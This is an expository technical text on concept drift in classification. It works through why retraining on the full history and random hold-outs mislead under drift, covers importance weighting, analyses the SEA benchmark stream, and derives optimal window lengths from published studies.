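Kuncheva and Žliobaitė's formula for a mixed training set gives the current error for any share of new data:

| Share of new examples in the pool | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
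|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error on current data | 26.1% | 24.4% | 22.1% | 18.8% | 16.6% | 16.0% | 15.9% |

With 90,000 old examples, the pool reaches 16.6% only after 270,000 new ones arrive. The analyst could also set the share in the table as a weight. Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, study models that minimize a weighted combination of the errors on two data sets, and show how to choose the weights from the sample sizes, the difference between the distributions and the complexity of the model. Full-history retraining fixes the weight of the new data at n_new/(n_old + n_new), regardless of how the distribution changed.

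### A random hold-out hides the failure

A careful analyst would test the pooled model before using it. The usual way is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure the error on the part set aside. A random part of this pool consists of 90% old examples and 10% new ones. On old data, the boundary at 0.9 misclassifies Φ(−0.9) = 18.4% of the first class and Φ(−1.1) = 13.6% of the second, 16.0% on average. The random hold-out therefore reports

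0.9 × 16.0% + 0.1 × 24.4% = 16.8%

which looks excellent for a problem where no classifier can do better than 15.9%. The model's actual error on the next example is half as high again.

The hold-out also ranks the candidates wrongly:

| Training data | Boundary | Error on old data | Error on current data | Error on a random hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only (frozen) | 1 | 15.9% | 26.1% | 16.9% |
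| Old and new | 0.9 | 16.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| New only | 0 | 26.1% | 15.9% | 25.1% |

The pooled model has the lowest hold-out error by eight points, so an analyst who selects on that error will choose it and discard the only model that fits the current distribution. Cross-validation on the pool repeats the same comparison several times, which leads to the same choice and makes the analyst more confident in it. It measures error on the pool correctly, but most of the pool is old data.

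Testing on the latest data avoids this. Suppose the analyst sets aside the last 2,000 examples and trains on the other 98,000. The pooled model now has a boundary of 0.92 and a test error of about 24.8%, while a model trained on only the remaining 8,000 new examples has a test error of 15.9%. With 2,000 test examples, each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference is much larger than sampling error. But the test block must come after the change. If the change had come only 500 examples ago, three quarters of the block would still be old data.

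Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, compared ways of estimating future error in a simulation with steady drift. They trained linear models and random forests on eight periods of data and used them to predict the ninth and tenth. In most settings, random cross-validation underestimated the error. Testing on the last period gave mostly unbiased estimates for the time immediately afterwards, but the true error rose quickly after that. These estimates were also noisy when data were scarce. To estimate error further ahead, the researchers recommend leaving a gap between training and test data equal in length to the model's intended period of use.

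Prequential evaluation with full-history retraining was also too optimistic in their simulation. One possible reason is steady drift. After one period of history, the average training example is one period older than the data to predict. After eight periods, it is 4.5 periods older. An average over the whole run includes the early tests, when the training data was more recent.

Setting aside the newest examples tends to make a model less accurate, because they are the most useful ones to train on. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industrial data sets with dates and found that learning methods ranked differently when tested in time order than when tested on random splits. They also examined 100 data sets from existing benchmarks. Among those without other defects, 53 could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it. In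 *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) used the TabReD data to study the validation set, the examples that developers set aside to choose between versions of a model. Three neural networks scored 1.62% better on average when trained right up to the test period than when the newest examples were reserved for validation.

Cai and Ye found that validating on a random set worked better than validating on the newest data, by 2.17% on average over eleven methods. They judged every model on later data, so this result does not show that error on a random hold-out is a good measure of future error. They preferred to validate on the oldest data and train on everything after it, which did as well as the random choice and gave steadier results. An analyst can use the latest block for both validation and training by first using it to decide which data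 to train on, and then retraining the chosen kind of model with that block included.

### Does adding the date as an input help?

The pooled average arises because old and new examples share the same x. If the model also receives the time t, its input is the pair (x, t), and no old example has the same pair as a new one, so the training data no longer conflict. In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series*, Read (2018) argues that examples in a drifting stream cannot be independent of each other, because earlier examples are evidence about which concept now applies. This is a reason to expect time to be informative.

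The next example always has a later time t than anything in the training set, so the model's prediction depends on how the learner extrapolates, which varies widely between learners.

A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, treats every future date like the most recent ones if time is one of those inputs. *Extracting Hidden Context* (Harries, Sammut and Horn, 1998) gives the example of a tree that predicts whether a market will rise. The tree tests the year first, then relies on one attribute for earlier years and another for later ones, so all future cases go down the later branch. It behaves as if it had a sliding window that starts at the last change, without anyone having to choose the window's length. In parts of the input space where the tree doesn't test time, it still uses the whole history.

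The tree first has to detect the change. With the two bell curves, splitting the data at the moment of the shift would lower the error on current data by more than eight points, but the error on the pooled data only from 16.8% to 15.9%. Tree algorithms choose their tests by the improvement on the training data, so they may not split at a recent change if few examples follow it. Harries and colleagues note that a tree may also split on time where nothing changed, place the same change at slightly different dates in different branches, or miss a change altogether.

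If the two bell curves move down at a constant speed, the log-odds of the second class are 2 · (x − b_t), where the boundary b_t falls in a straight line. A logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, can represent this exactly when its inputs are x and t. Pooling then does no harm, and every old example helps to estimate the speed. But when the drift stops, the model's boundary keeps moving because a linear model extrapolates the trend.

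A linear model that takes the date as an input fits an abrupt change poorly. Suppose the correct boundary was at 1 for the first nine tenths of the history and at 0 for the last tenth. The least-squares line through these positions falls only to 0.63 by the end. A boundary at 0.63 has an error of 20.4% on current data, compared with 24.4% for the model without the date and 15.9% for the correct boundary.

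Cai and Ye tried several ways of giving the date to three neural networks on the TabReD data. Using the raw timestamp lowered the average score by 0.05%, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second lowered it by 0.39%. The best option was an embedding, a set of learned features built from sine and cosine waves with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods, plus a linear trend. It raised the average score by 0.54%, with most of the gain in the simplest network. This gain is modest, and the design favours patterns that repeat. The model can continue a weekly cycle it has seen a hundred times, but it has no earlier cycle from which to learn the effects of a new law or a new type of fraud.

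Cai and Ye use the date differently in a later paper, *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025). They use it to adjust the scale and skewness of each feature, because they think the meaning of a value drifts. A rent that was high ten years ago may be ordinary now. If only the scale has changed, this adjustment makes a value mean the same thing in old and new examples, so pooling them becomes reasonable again.

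The date often stands in for something more specific, which Widmer and Kubat call the hidden context. Recording that context as an input removes the conflict between old and new examples, and the model doesn't have to extrapolate as long as the current context has occurred before.

### When the relationship has not changed

*Systematic data selection to mine concept-drifting data streams* (2004) criticizes the habit of adding old data to new on the assumption that more data is always better, and compares blind pooling to gambling. The formula for η_pool shows when pooling helps.

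The simplest case is pure covariate shift, where η_old(x) = η_new(x). Any weighted average of the two is then the same number, so a flexible model trained on the pooled data approaches the right answer everywhere. The old examples only help, because they cover inputs that may be too rare in the recent data.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a strong version of this for models with a fixed set of parameters. They call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y given x). Under covariate shift, ordinary training by maximum likelihood is then optimal up to a constant factor, with every example weighted equally. The excess loss on the new inputs is proportional to

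Tr(I_new · I_train⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples. The matrices I_new and I_train are the Fisher information, which measures how much an average example from the new or the training distribution reveals about the parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries.

For a regression line through the origin with a single feature x, the Fisher information is proportional to the average of x². Suppose x² averaged 1 over 90,000 old examples and averages 4 over 10,000 new ones. The old data then contribute 90,000 units of information and the new data 40,000, so training on both gives an excess loss 3.25 times smaller (130,000/40,000) than training on the new data alone.

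A flexible model needs some training examples from the region where the new inputs fall, and when old and new data are pooled, only the new data may provide them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can fit almost any shape within the range of its training data, but it cannot extend a trend beyond that range. In the simulation by Hornung and colleagues, random cross-validation was too optimistic for random forests even when only the inputs drifted, but it was accurate for linear models because the true relationship was linear.

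### Importance weighting when the model is too simple

A model that cannot represent the true relationship has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on which inputs are common. Consider a quantity y that equals x², and an analyst who fits a straight line by least squares. The input takes only the values 0, 1 and 2, and its frequencies change:

| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 0 | 1 | 4 |
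| Share of old inputs | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of new inputs | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Share in a pool of 90% old and 10% new | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Importance weight | 0.22 | 1 | 3.57 |

There is no real drift, since y depends on x in the same way throughout. On new inputs, the line fitted to old data has an average squared error of 0.50, the line fitted to old and new data together has 0.39, and the best possible line has 0.18. The line fitted to both is close at x = 0, where there are now few inputs, but predicts 3.26 instead of 4 at x = 2, where half of the new inputs lie.

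Importance weighting corrects this. It multiplies the loss of each training example by the ratio

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_pool(x)

which is the last row of the table. An example with x = 2 counts 3.57 times and one with x = 0 about a fifth. In expectation, the weighted loss over the pool equals the ordinary loss over new inputs, so the fitted line approaches the one with error 0.18. The old data still contribute. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, 100,000 pooled examples with these weights are worth about 45,000 examples from the present, compared with the 10,000 that actually came from it.

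The analyst would not have needed the weights if they had estimated a separate value of y for each x. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, trace this contrast to a 2000 study by Shimodaira and extend it to kernel ridge regression, a family that runs from straight lines to very flexible curves. As data accumulate, the fitted function approaches the family's best approximation for the weighted training inputs. If the family contains the true function, the fit approaches that function under any weighting. Otherwise, only the right weights lead to the best approximation for the new inputs. Ge and colleagues add that when the family contains the true function, weighting is less efficient than ordinary training because it effectively discards part of the sample.

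The weights depend on an estimated ratio of input densities, and errors in that estimate affect the model. Very large weights also make the result depend on a few examples, and Gogolashvili and colleagues show that capping them can speed up learning. Pooling old and new data already caps the weights: if a tenth of the pool is new, p_pool(x) is at least a tenth of p_new(x), so the weight p_new(x)/p_pool(x) cannot exceed 10.

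Importance weighting does not correct real drift. The weight depends on x alone, so at any given input it multiplies old and new examples by the same factor and leaves η_pool(x) unchanged.

### Parts of the input space that did not change

Even real drift rarely changes the label of every input. The formula for η_pool applies to each x separately, so old examples mislead only where the relationship has changed. When the user took up prize competitions, the spam rate among messages without the word "prize" stayed at 10%. Old messages without that word are therefore as useful as new ones, and deleting them would leave the filter with a tenth of the evidence. In SEA, an artificial stream that researchers often use to test methods for drift, labels likewise conflict only in a band between two thresholds.

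If the model only has to pick a label, η_old(x) and η_new(x) need only be on the same side of one half. Their average is then on that side too, so the pooled label is right even though the probability may be wrong.

Some methods try to keep the harmless old examples and remove the rest. Black and Hickey (1999) attach a time stamp to each batch of examples and check whether the stamp helps predict the label. They use the result to remove examples that are no longer valid and keep the rest, whatever their age. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *A Drift Region-Based Data Sample Filtering Method*, start by asking where in the input space the drift occurred. Both approaches need enough new labels in each region to tell whether it has changed, and few are available soon after a change.

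### Concepts that return

When an earlier concept returns, the examples from its previous appearance follow the current distribution, and they may far outnumber the examples collected since its return. Pooling the entire history can still fail. If two concepts give some inputs opposite labels and each concept accounts for half the data, the pool supports both labels equally, and the model learns nothing about how to label those inputs. The training set has to include the periods that share the current concept and leave out the others.

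Harries and colleagues built Splice, a program that finds such periods. It trains a decision tree with time among the inputs and cuts the history wherever the tree splits on time. It then groups the intervals on which the same piece of the tree predicts well, and trains a new tree without time on each group. On a stream that ran twice through the three concepts from the STAGGER experiments, Splice recovered all three but also produced one that was not in the data.

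Wu and colleagues test directly whether two periods belong together. They measure a model's error on the recent segment after training it on the stored data, then subtract its error when trained on the recent segment itself. If the difference is at most two percentage points, they merge the stored data and the recent segment. The second error comes from cross-validation within the segment, so the model never predicts rows it was trained on. In distinguishing same from different concepts, the test was correct for all 144 pairs of artificial segments.

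Old data from a returning concept are more useful when the model would take longer to relearn that concept. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model learned concepts made of 5 clusters from 50 rows but needed more than 1,000 rows for concepts made of 100 clusters, so stored examples save much time only for the latter. Removing the stored data lowered accuracy by an average of 5.6 points on 24 artificial streams but only 0.35 points on 29 real ones.

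## The SEA stream, worked through

In an artificial stream, the researcher sets the changes and so knows exactly what changed and when, which nobody knows for a real stream. For SEA, the best-known artificial stream, a short calculation shows how much retraining on the full history hurts performance. The stream is named after the algorithm that Street and Kim (2001) introduced and tested on it in *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification*. In that algorithm, decision trees trained on successive chunks of data vote on each label.

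### Definition

Each example has three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which the generator draws independently and uniformly between 0 and 10. The label is 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≤ θ and 0 otherwise, where θ is a threshold that changes during the stream. The third input has no effect on the label, but the learner has to infer this from the data.

Kolter and Maloof (2003), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, rebuilt the stream with 50,000 training examples in four blocks of 12,500. The threshold was 8 in the first block, then 9, 7 and 9.5. They ran one version with noise in 10% of the labels and one without. The *SEA* generator in Frouros, a Python library for drift detection, also defaults to 12,500 examples per block and 10% noise.

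The pairs (x₁, x₂) fill a square with an area of 100. When θ is at most 10, the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ θ cuts off a right-angled triangle with two sides of length θ and an area of θ²/2, so the share of inputs with label 1, before noise, is θ²/200.

| Block | Threshold θ | Share with label 1 | Inputs whose label differs from the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32.0% | – |
| 2 | 9 | 40.5% | 8.5% |
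| 3 | 7 | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 9.5 | 45.1% | 20.6% |

The inputs have the same distribution throughout, so all the drift in SEA is real drift. It is also partial, because inputs with a sum of at most 7 always have label 1 and those with a sum above 9.5 always have label 0. These inputs make up 79.4% of the stream, and a model that never adapts still classifies them correctly.

Flipping 10% of the labels limits every classifier to an expected accuracy of 90%. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction e of the clean labels is wrong on 0.9e + 0.1(1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.8e of the noisy ones. This formula lets us compare results on noisy labels with calculations on clean ones.

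### Many streams called SEA

Researchers use the name SEA for a family of streams. *New Ensemble Methods For Evolving Data Streams* (Bifet, Holmes and colleagues, 2009) uses the thresholds 9, 8, 7 and 9.5, in that order, and generates a million examples. *GOOWE* (2017) has one version with a million examples and a change every 250,000, and another with two million and a change every 200,000. In *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (2018), the threshold changes every 200 or 500 examples and ranges from 3 to 16, so the share of inputs below it ranges from 4.5% to 92%. With so few examples per concept, a learner has to cope with small samples as well as old data. *Drift-Aware Multi-Memory Model for Imbalanced Data Streams* (2020) makes one class ten times rarer than the other.

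Software packages implement SEA differently. By default, scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.data.SEAGenerator* adds no noise, while CapyMOA, a Python interface to the stream-mining software MOA, flips 10% of labels. scikit-multiflow numbers the four thresholds from 0 and CapyMOA numbers them from 1, so "function 3" means a threshold of 9.5 in scikit-multiflow and 7 in CapyMOA. In scikit-multiflow, inputs at or below the threshold have label 0. Sequential Parameter Optimization's *synth* also counts inputs above the threshold as positive, but Kolter and Maloof's target class lies below it. Accuracy is the same either way, but F1 depends on which class is positive.

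The scikit-multiflow documentation states the noise rule backwards. Under the rule as written, a noise setting of 0.28 would flip 72% of the labels, but only 4 of the 11 labels in the documentation's printed example are flipped.

Both packages can also balance the classes. To keep the classes equal at every threshold, the generator must change how often it produces inputs on each side of the threshold, so P(x) shifts along with P(y given x).

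### Full-history retraining, calculated

The error rates in this calculation are derived, not measured. They refer to noise-free labels and rest on four assumptions:

- The model retrains after every example, and each label arrives immediately.
- Examples are plentiful enough to make random variation negligible.
- The learner is flexible enough to choose the majority label separately in each band of x₁ + x₂.
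- The noise rate is the same in all blocks, so one new example offsets one old one.

The label changes in three bands only:

| Sum x₁ + x₂ | Share of inputs | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | 7.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 8.5% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 to 9.5 | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In block 2, the band from 8 to 9 switches from label 0 to label 1. Block 1 had 12,500 examples, and those in this band were all labeled 0. Block 2 doesn't supply an equal number labeled 1 until its last example, so the model keeps its boundary at 8 and mislabels the band for the whole block.

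Block 3 lowers the threshold to 7. The band from 8 to 9 starts with equal numbers of ones and zeros, so the first new examples tip the majority to 0, which is now correct. In the band from 7 to 8, the ones from the first two blocks outnumber the new zeros throughout block 3, so the learned boundary stays at 8 again.

In block 4 the threshold rises to 9.5. Points in the band from 8 to 9 were labeled 0 in two of the earlier blocks and 1 in the other, so the new 1s only bring the labels to a tie when the stream ends. In the band from 9 to 9.5, the 0s from three earlier blocks outnumber the new 1s. The retrained model's boundary is therefore still 8, the same as that of a frozen model trained on block 1.

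A model trained on a sliding window of the latest 2,500 examples switches to the new labels 1,250 examples after each change, when half of the window is new.

| Block | Threshold | Error of full history, and of the frozen model | Error of the window, first 1,250 examples | Error of the window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5% | 16.0% | 0 |
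| 4 | 9.5 | 13.1% | 20.6% | 0 |

Over the whole stream, full-history retraining has an average error of 7.3%, or about 3,640 mistakes in 50,000 predictions. The window's average error is 1.1%, or about 560 mistakes. Just after the second and third changes, the window does worse than the full history because it had fitted the previous threshold perfectly, and the new threshold is further from that one than from the full-history model's threshold of 8.

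The 7.3% does not depend on the order of the blocks. Suppose we keep a tally for each band, adding one for every block with label 1 and subtracting one for every block with label 0. The full-history model is wrong throughout any block that moves the tally towards zero and right in any block that moves it away. Each move towards zero undoes one earlier move away, so the number of wrong blocks equals the number of blocks with the rarer label. That is one block for the first band, two for the second and one for the third, which gives (7.5 + 2 × 8.5 + 4.6)/4 = 7.3%.

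This is also the error of the best fixed boundary chosen with hindsight for the entire stream, so 50,000 rounds of retraining have not made the full-history model any better than a rule that never changes. A frozen model's average error depends on which threshold comes first. It is also 7.3% if the first threshold is 8 or 9, but rises to 9.6% for a first threshold of 9.5 and 11.0% for a first threshold of 7.

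A longer stream does not help the full-history model either. With blocks of 250,000 examples, its average error is still 7.3%, because the numbers of old and new examples grow in proportion. The windowed model still needs only 1,250 examples after each change, so its average error falls below 0.1%.

The window's advantage is smaller in practice, since 2,500 noisy examples do not determine the boundary exactly. The problem is worse for decision trees, which test one feature at a time and so have to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With θ = 8 and k equal steps, the best staircase misclassifies 16/k per cent of points, or 2% with eight steps and 1% with sixteen. Each additional step takes more data to place.

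### Making the change gradual

Bifet and colleagues devised a way to turn any two generators into a gradual drift, and built it into MOA. The program mixes the old and new concepts, and the probability that example t comes from the new one is

f(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(t − t₀)/W))

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and W its width. The curve is S-shaped and is known as a sigmoid. At t₀ both concepts are equally likely. The factor 4 makes the slope there 1/W, so that a straight line with the same slope would go from 0 to 1 in exactly W examples. For an abrupt change, the user sets W to 1. For several changes, one mixture serves as an input to the next.

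*A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* had already proposed mixing any number of sources in proportions that vary over time. The sigmoid is a special case in which two parameters determine those proportions.

The old concept keeps supplying examples after the window of width W ends. Gomes and Bifet (2017), in *Tutorial 5*, write that all examples come from the new concept once the window of change is over, but by the formula, 12% still come from the old concept at t₀ + W/2, and 1.8% at t₀ + W. With their midpoint of 50,000 and width of 20,000, the 12% point is at example 60,000. Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026), in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, instead use a probability that changes linearly within a window.

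In SEA, this kind of gradual drift has a peculiar effect. The mixture changes only the labels in the disputed band, where the proportion of new labels rises smoothly, but the best label for the band flips at the single moment when f(t) passes one half. The best boundary therefore jumps at t₀, as in an abrupt drift. The lowest possible error changes smoothly, since around t₀ the band contains both labels. If a share m of inputs falls in the band, even a perfect classifier errs on m · min(f(t), 1 − f(t)) of them. Summed over the transition, this comes to

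m · W · (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 · m · W

mistakes. In the million-example stream of Bifet and colleagues, the three bands hold 8.5%, 7.5% and 20.6% of the inputs. With W = 50,000 that makes about 6,350 unavoidable mistakes, which lower the best possible accuracy on noisy labels from 90% to about 89.5%.

A model that keeps the old boundary is no less accurate overall when the change is slower. Before t₀ it misclassifies early examples from the new concept, but after t₀ it correctly classifies an equal number of late examples from the old one.

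Gomes and Bifet consider this mixing method impractical for incremental drift, so they use another generator whose boundary rotates slightly after each example.

### Published results

Bifet and colleagues measured prequential accuracy on their version with W = 50, where the drift is nearly abrupt, and with W = 50,000. The Hoeffding tree in the table is a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, without storing them. Bagging combines the votes of several trees, each trained on a random resampling of the stream.

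| Method | Accuracy, W = 50 | Accuracy, W = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 83.87% | 83.87% |
| One Hoeffding tree | 84.89% | 84.87% |
| Bagging, ten Hoeffding trees | 85.45% | 85.34% |
| One Hoeffding tree with a drift detector | 88.27% | 88.07% |
| Bagging with a drift detector | 88.58% | 88.53% |
| Bagging with trees of different sizes, weighted and regularly replaced | 88.89% | 88.30% |

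The first three methods cannot discard old data. If the stream had MOA's usual 10% noise and blocks of equal length, the calculation for full-history retraining gives a predicted accuracy of 90 − 0.8 × 7.3 = 84.2%, whatever the order of the thresholds. Naive Bayes scored within a point below this, and the single tree within a point above. The tree may have done slightly better because the new leaves created by a split start collecting statistics from scratch, which weakens the influence of the oldest examples.

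The effect of W also fits. Naive Bayes and the single tree scored almost the same at both widths, as expected of models that keep their old boundary. The three methods that discard old data lost between 0.05 and 0.6 points, while the best possible accuracy fell by half a point.

On noise-free labels, the best result at W = 50 corresponds to an error of about 1.4%. The single tree had an error of about 6.4% without a drift detector and 2.2% with one, so forgetting removed roughly two thirds of its error.

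Kolter and Maloof tested learners after every training example and averaged ten runs. Naive Bayes restarted at each true change did best, and their own method came close without being given the times of the changes. Naive Bayes trained on all the examples did worst. In the tutorial's example, the threshold moves from 7 to 9 around example 50,000, and the accuracy of naive Bayes drops. It has not recovered when the run ends at example 100,000, when there are only about as many new examples as old ones.

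In a longer 2007 article, Kolter and Maloof report about 92% accuracy for Street and Kim's own method. No classifier could reach that if 10% of the test labels were flipped at random, so the test labels must have contained fewer errors. "10% noise" may have meant giving a tenth of the examples a randomly chosen label, which would be wrong only half the time. Accuracies on SEA are comparable only between experiments that treat noise the same way.

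Competing methods often get similar results. Brzezinski and Stefanowski, in *Combining block-based and online methods in learning ensembles*, generated a million examples with 10% noise and three sudden changes. Their ensemble adds a new tree after every d examples and weights each tree by its error on the latest d. Its accuracy was 89.41% with d = 500 and 89.15% with d = 2,000, both within a point of the 90% ceiling. But a poorly chosen way of forgetting can reduce accuracy as much as not forgetting. When they added a drift detector to an older ensemble, its accuracy on the same stream fell from 88.60% to 83.92%, about what the calculation gives for a model trained on the full history. By their account, each alarm left the ensemble with weak classifiers.

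### What SEA tests and what it leaves out

SEA tests whether a method stops relying on old labels soon after they become wrong, while tolerating noise and ignoring an irrelevant input. It no longer distinguishes good methods from very good ones. Assis and colleagues tried several kinds of tree inside five ensembles on six versions of SEA, with sudden, gradual and recurring changes. On their artificial streams, including SEA, changing the kind of tree made almost no difference to F1. They attribute this to the concepts being simple enough for trees to learn quickly. Their new trees improved results mainly on real data with many classes.

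Because the SEA stream is artificial, anyone can generate a new copy with a different random seed and repeat the experiment, whereas a real stream happened only once. Published files give up this advantage in return for a common benchmark. They include OpenML's *SEA(50000)* (2014), which has a million examples, and a version from TU Eindhoven, which has a separate test set for each of the four concepts. The change points in the stream are also known, so researchers can measure how long a drift detector takes to react. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) gives this as the reason experiments on drift detection almost always use artificial streams, although their concepts may not represent real data reliably. The underlying difficulty, according to *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*, is that a programmer can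 simulate endless kinds of change, and it is hard to say which are realistic.

Because the change points are known, a researcher may also be tempted to choose a window length that suits a change every 12,500 examples. That length may work poorly on a stream with irregular changes.

The examples are also independent of each other, so once the inputs and the current threshold are known, the previous label doesn't help predict the next one. The persistence baseline, which predicts that the next label will be the same as the last, is right on only about 55% of SEA's noise-free labels. On streams where labels come in long runs, this baseline can be hard to beat, and a method can score well by following the latest labels without learning how they depend on the inputs. That strategy doesn't work on SEA, so testing on SEA can't show which methods would rely on it elsewhere.

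A SEA concept has only two relevant inputs and one straight boundary, so a few thousand examples are enough to learn a new one well. Discarding old data therefore barely reduces accuracy. On a problem with hundreds of relevant inputs, a model trained only on recent data might be worse than one trained on old and new data together, even after real drift.

SEA experiments normally supply each label right after the prediction. If the labels arrived 5,000 examples late, the window of 2,500 would need 6,250 examples to catch up after each change, and its average error would rise from 1.1% to 5.6%. The full-history model's error would stay at 7.3%, so the window would lose most of its advantage.

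## How much history to keep

On SEA, a model trained on a window of 2,500 examples made far fewer mistakes than one trained on the full history, and with a shorter window it would have recovered from each change even sooner. But a model trained on fewer examples depends more on which examples it happens to get. The best window length balances lag against this sampling error, so it depends on how fast the data change, how noisy they are and how complex the model is.

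### A target that moves steadily

The trade-off is simplest when the task is to estimate a single number. Suppose the average of some quantity moves by v with every example, always in the same direction, and each observation is the current average plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. An analyst estimates the current average by the mean of the latest W observations. These are about W/2 examples old on average, so the estimate lags by about vW/2. The noise contributes a variance of σ²/W. The expected squared error is therefore

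σ²/W + v²W²/4

The derivative, −σ²/W² + v²W/2, is zero at

W = (2σ²/v²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is the cube root of 2,000,000, or about 126 examples. The table shows other windows after 10,000 examples. The total error is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Window | 10 | 50 | 126 | 250 | 1,000 | 10,000 (full history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 5 |
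| Error from noise | 0.316 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Total error | 0.316 | 0.144 | 0.109 | 0.140 | 0.501 | 5.0 |

The mean of the full history has almost no noise, but it lags the current mean by five standard deviations. After t examples its lag is vt/2, where v is the drift per example, and this grows without limit. An estimate frozen at the start would lag by vt, so retraining on everything only halves the lag.

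The same numbers apply to the two bell curves with means 2 apart if both classes move down by 0.001 per example, because the boundary of a nearest-mean classifier also has a variance of 1/W. With a window of 126, the classifier's average error is about 0.14 percentage points above the unavoidable 15.9%. With the full history, its boundary lags by 1 after 2,000 examples, and its error is 26.1%, the same as a frozen model's after a shift of 1. After 10,000 examples the boundary lags by 5, so the classifier assigns nearly everything to one class and its error is 50%.

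Small mistakes in the window's length add little to the total error. A window half the best length raises the total error by 19%, and one twice the best length raises it by 29%. The best length also changes by a smaller factor than the drift rate. If v is ten times larger, the best window is 4.6 times shorter, or 27 examples.

The formula applies when every step goes in the same direction. If each step of size v goes up or down at random, many steps cancel out, and the mean squared lag is only about v²W/3. The best window is then √3 · σ/v, or about 1,730 examples, almost fourteen times as long as when steps of the same size all go one way.

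### One abrupt change

For abrupt drift, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė derive the best window size for a period of T examples in which the distribution changes once.

A small training set reduces accuracy even when the data distribution is stable. For two normally distributed classes, a classifier trained on W examples has an error about 2f/W above the value it approaches as W grows, where f depends on the kind of classifier, the number of features and the distance between the classes.

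The other cost comes from the change. Immediately afterwards, the error jumps by some amount J, and it falls back as the window fills with new examples. If the fall follows a straight line, the average excess over those W examples is J/2. Spread over the whole period, that is WJ/(2T). The total is

extra error = 2f/W + WJ/(2T)

and its minimum is at

W = 2 · √(T·f/J)

If J is zero, the best window is infinitely long and keeps all the data. If the classes move but their shapes and the distance between them stay the same, the timing of the change within the period doesn't matter, as long as the window has time to refill. Otherwise, f and the lowest error differ before and after the change, so the formula must also include when the change happens.

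Kuncheva and Žliobaitė checked the formula on two classes one standard deviation apart that both shift by one, with T = 200. The formula gives a window of 22, while a direct search, using an expression that follows the error through the transition step by step, gives 26. The formula's straight line overstates the error during the transition because the actual error falls fastest at the start, so long windows look worse than they are. The difference matters little because both error curves are nearly flat around their minimum.

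For the bell curves 2 apart with a shift of 1, f is about 0.06 and J is 10.3 points. With one change in 10,000 examples, the best window is about 153 examples, and its two sources of extra error together add 0.16 points to the average error. If the change comes halfway through, a nearest-mean classifier trained on the full history averages about 5.5 points above the minimum error in the second half, or 2.7 points over the whole period.

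Because an analyst rarely knows T or J in advance, Kuncheva and Žliobaitė turned the formula into a rule, called Resize, that sets the window after every example. It uses the current window's length as T and the classifier's current error as J, which assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that every mistake is due to drift. That assumption is false for the bell curves, where the error is about 16% even with no drift, and the rule would cut a window of 20 examples to 5.

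### Error bounds for drifting distributions

Learning theory has a version of the trade-off that holds for any family of classifiers and any pattern of slow drift, given a measure of the family's complexity and a limit on the drift.

The complexity ν is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with k features, ν = k + 1. The drift limit Δ is the most that the probability of any event can change from one example to the next.

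Suppose a learner picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the latest r examples. Apart from constant factors, its excess error over the best classifier in the family is at most

√(ν/r) + rΔ

The first term is the sampling error. The second is the drift error, because the oldest example in the window comes from a distribution at most about rΔ away from the current one. The terms are equal when r = (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and each is then (νΔ)^(1/3).

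With nine features, ν = 10. If Δ = 0.0001, the window is 1,000 examples and each term is 0.1. A history of 10,000 examples would have a drift term of 1, so the bound would not limit the error. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the window grows to 100,000 and each term falls to 0.01. The terms scale with the cube root of the drift rate, as does the total error of the steadily moving average at its best window, where the rate is v.

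The theory began with a simpler case, in which the inputs always come from the same distribution and labels have no noise, but the rule that assigns the labels can change for a fraction Δ of inputs between examples. For this case, Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, gave an algorithm that uses only the latest examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It can keep the error below ε if Δ is at most about ε²/(ν · ln(1/ε)), where ν is the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, a measure of its complexity. They also proved that for linear classifiers no algorithm can tolerate a drift of more than a constant times ε²/ν per example, even with unlimited computing power.

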